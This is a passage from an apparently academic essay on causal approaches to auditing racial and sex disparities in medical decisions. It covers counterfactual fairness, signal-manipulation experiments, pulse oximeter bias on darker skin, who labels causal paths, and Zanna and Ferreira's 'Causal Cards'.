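They add that the counterfactual is vague even if race can vary. Whether "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" is true depends on which imagined Nora counts as most similar to the real one. She might have the same school and parental income, or those typical of her new group. These choices can produce opposite answers, and no fact about Nora determines which choice is right.

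The argument rules out constructivism too quickly. Whether race is biological or social, a doctor can treat a patient differently on learning that she is Black, and an experimenter can change what the doctor learns. Kusner and colleagues had already suggested experiments on the perception of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people do not agree on what it is to perceive race, but the lupus experiment described earlier did not require agreement, because each doctor only had to read the word "Black" or "white" and respond.

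Their practical advice is easier to accept. They list ten kinds of assumption that designers should state before using counterfactuals, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what is lost by turning it into a variable. They do not call for a ban, and they note that medicine sometimes treats race or gender as an acceptable part of research, as in prostate cancer screening. *Causal agnosticism about race* defends the more cautious position that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes are often not met.

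### Changing something other than race

Epidemiologists have found a way to interpret racial differences causally without imagining that anyone's race changes. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) set out to do this in *How to Reduce Racial Disparities?*, and VanderWeele (2015) describes the method in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*. Researchers ask how much of a racial inequality would remain if they could equalise something else, such as income in adulthood. In the scan example, equalising insurance would remove 6 of the 15 points and leave 9.

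The racial gap that remains after adjusting for social position does not measure discrimination. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* warns that this remaining "race effect" can be too large when researchers measure social position badly, and too small when it leaves out effects that run through social position. It also matters when researchers measure social position. At birth it may be a confounder, because earlier history shaped it, but in adulthood it is often a mediator.

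Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticise this kind of question too, because it describes an imagined world and cannot show whether a practice is discriminatory in the real one. That limits its use, but it can still help a health department that wants to know how much extending insurance would narrow a gap.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a bundle of elements, some of which researchers can change or compare even though they cannot change the whole. In medicine, these elements might include skin colour, neighbourhood and dialect. Auditors could then identify which element makes a difference, which is more useful to a hospital than a single figure for race.

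### Changing the signal

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks the bundle leaves out an important distinction between race and the signals from which people infer it. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar CVs with stereotypically white or Black names, and the CVs with white names got more replies. On Weinberger's account, the names are signals of race rather than parts of it. The experimenters first surveyed people about how they perceived the names, and dropped some, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were common among Black Americans but that respondents did not see as Black names.

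In such a test, the experimenter changes the signal to what it would be if the category were different, but not the category itself. The lupus experiment has the same form. The 12-point gap in how often doctors thought of lupus is an effect of the patient's apparent sex, and calculating it doesn't require deciding what sex is. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* reports that epidemiologists have described experiments with randomly labelled fictitious patients as well-defined interventions, though some say it remains unclear what counts as discrimination.

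Weinberger accepts that race is socially constructed but argues that experiments can still test its effects. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Society values originals more than perfect forgeries, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original. But an experimenter can list an original as a forgery and see how far the price falls.

The method breaks down when there are too many signals. After the 2016 American presidential debates, academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many viewers disliked the male Clinton more, partly because he smiled so much. This did not prove that viewers of the real debate were unbiased, because people read a man's smile differently from a woman's. A fairer test might also have changed the smiling, then the tone of voice, and so on with no clear place to stop. At that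 point, Weinberger says, asking how Clinton would have fared as a man is hardly different from asking how society treats male and female politicians.

Auditors can therefore generally be most confident when they change one word in a written case and rerun a language model, provided they allow for random variation. In-person examinations are harder to test, because accent, clothes and manner also carry information about race and class. Counterfactual fairness applied to a whole health record is the hardest to test, because it changes everything that the patient's race affected over a lifetime. Weinberger also concedes that his method cannot separate race from class, since whoever chooses the signals has already assumed where the boundary between them lies.

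He thinks we would lose too much by giving up causal claims about race. The law, for example, has to distinguish an employer who rejects someone because of race from one who rejects someone out of simple dislike. *What is perceived when race is perceived* agrees that tests of discrimination are possible, but argues that each one depends on theories of what race is and what treatment is fair, which researchers seldom state. Even if a clean experiment shows that the word "Black" changed a diagnosis, the auditor still has to explain why it should not have.

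### Skin pigment and pulse oximeters

Pulse oximeters show how useful it can be to look beyond race for a physical mechanism. The device shines red and infrared light through a finger and uses the amount that gets through to estimate the blood's oxygen level. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device tends to read too high on darker skin. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples from arteries. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which usually looks safe, the true level was below 88% for 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of readings from white patients.

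The researchers knew patients' recorded race but not their skin pigment. Suppose an oximeter misses low oxygen in 4% of people with light skin and 16% of people with dark skin, and that all the white patients have light skin. At a hospital where 75% of Black patients have dark skin, it misses 13% of cases in Black patients. At a hospital where 25% do, it misses 7%. The same device produces a racial gap of 9 points at the first hospital and 3 points at the second. A comparison of Black and white patients would also leave out dark-skinned patients from South Asia.

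An arrow from race to pigment would be misleading here. Ancestry affects skin colour, and society uses skin colour to assign race, so pigment is closer to a cause of the classification than a result of it. An auditor who compares patients by measured pigment does not have to decide how race and pigment are causally related. The US Food and Drug Administration moved in the same direction in draft guidance of January 2025, which recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 150 people and assess skin tone directly. The agency's 2013 guidance had recommended at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin.

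This gap is also easy to judge as unfair, because the reading is wrong about the patient's body, and clinical need, preference or insurance cannot justify that. Historians of the industry are better placed than physicists to explain why manufacturers tested on so few people with dark skin. Hospitals should keep recording race as well as skin tone, because a doctor may respond more slowly to a Black patient's low reading, however light or dark the patient's skin.

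### Who should label the paths

Most gaps are harder to judge than the oximeter's, so the verdict can depend on who labels the causal paths as permissible or not. Clinicians know which variables bear on treatment, and an auditor needs them to say whether arrival time changes the value of a scan. But their professional criteria can also be disputed. Jackson mentions that transplant teams often consider how much social support a patient will have after surgery. If fewer Black patients reach the waiting list partly for this reason, a team that labelled the path permissible would be judging its own criterion to be fair.

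Patients know about obstacles that hospitals do not record, such as an employer who refuses time off or a clinic that treated them badly. But a few patients on a panel cannot speak for everyone with the disease, and people who have given up on the hospital are unlikely to join. The wider public pays for much of the care and can claim a say in what it owes to people without insurance. Jackson ties the distribution of medical goods to norms society shares, but a majority may be comfortable with rules that harm a minority.

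Courts have the authority to settle disputes, and sometimes they must choose between counterfactuals that evidence cannot rank. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes the US Supreme Court's description of its test, "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", from a 2020 case about employees dismissed for being gay. Weinberger explains that the result depends on which comparison is used. A man dismissed for having a husband would have kept his job as a woman with a husband, but not as a woman with a wife. The Court used the first comparison and found sex discrimination.

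Legal answers also change, as the 2026 repeal of disparate impact liability under Title VI shows. A hospital that uses current law to label causal paths as fair or unfair may have to relabel them after the next election, even if its patients have not changed.

These strengths suggest dividing the work. Clinicians can explain what each variable does, and patients can point out what the record omits. A body that includes patients and people from outside the hospital can then label the paths as fair or unfair before anyone calculates a gap, treating the law as a minimum standard. Where the members cannot agree, the auditor can report the gap under each set of labels, as in the scan example, and leave the hospital's board to defend its choice in public.

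### Causal Cards

Zanna and Ferreira propose a form for recording such disagreements. They worry about "causal authority", the weight that an institution gives to a causal explanation once it supports a decision. A finding that depends on one graph can turn into a flat statement that race has no effect. To prevent this, they set four requirements:

- Analysts disclose the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion.
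- Other people can challenge the conclusion where defensible alternatives exist.
- "Unresolved" counts as a legitimate result.
- The strength of a claim, and of any action based on it, stays in proportion to the evidence.

A Causal Card is a six-field form that accompanies an audit and records these requirements. Zanna and Ferreira fill one in for American income data, for which three causal discovery algorithms gave different results. PC found a direct path from sex to salary and several indirect ones. GES found a direct path from sex and none from race. FCI found a fully directed path only from marital status. On the card, they label the result "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" and warn against making unqualified claims about discrimination based on any one of the graphs.

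The hospital with the 15-point gap in scans could complete a card like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context and claim | Doctors' scan decisions are fair to Black and white patients |
| Causal representation | Clinicians' graph, with paths from race through insurance and arrival time and no direct arrow |
| Assumptions and omissions | Insurance does not affect arrival time; no data on time off work or earlier experiences of care |
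| Stability | Disparity of 0, 6, 9 or 15 points, depending on which variables are allowable |
| Status of the claim | Assumption-sensitive |
| Response | Stop using insurance in scan decisions; record why patients arrive late; review in a year |

Zanna and Ferreira assign the status to a particular claim, not to the whole graph. The hospital could call the absence of a direct effect "stable" if it held under every plausible graph, and still leave the broader claim of fairness open.

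The card may change little in practice. Zanna and Ferreira acknowledge that they have not tested whether reading one changes anyone's decisions. They also warn that the hospital, which would fill in its own card, could exaggerate uncertainty to put off a costly remedy or play it down to get a tool approved. They offer no general rule for which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include, so a developer could list only harmless ones. Writing the card also takes expertise that small hospitals may lack.

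A card would probably have more influence if a regulator or patients' group could demand to see it and the hospital had to answer objections. Researchers could test whether a card affects decisions by giving hospital committees the same audit, including a card for only half of them, and comparing which tools they approve and what conditions they set.
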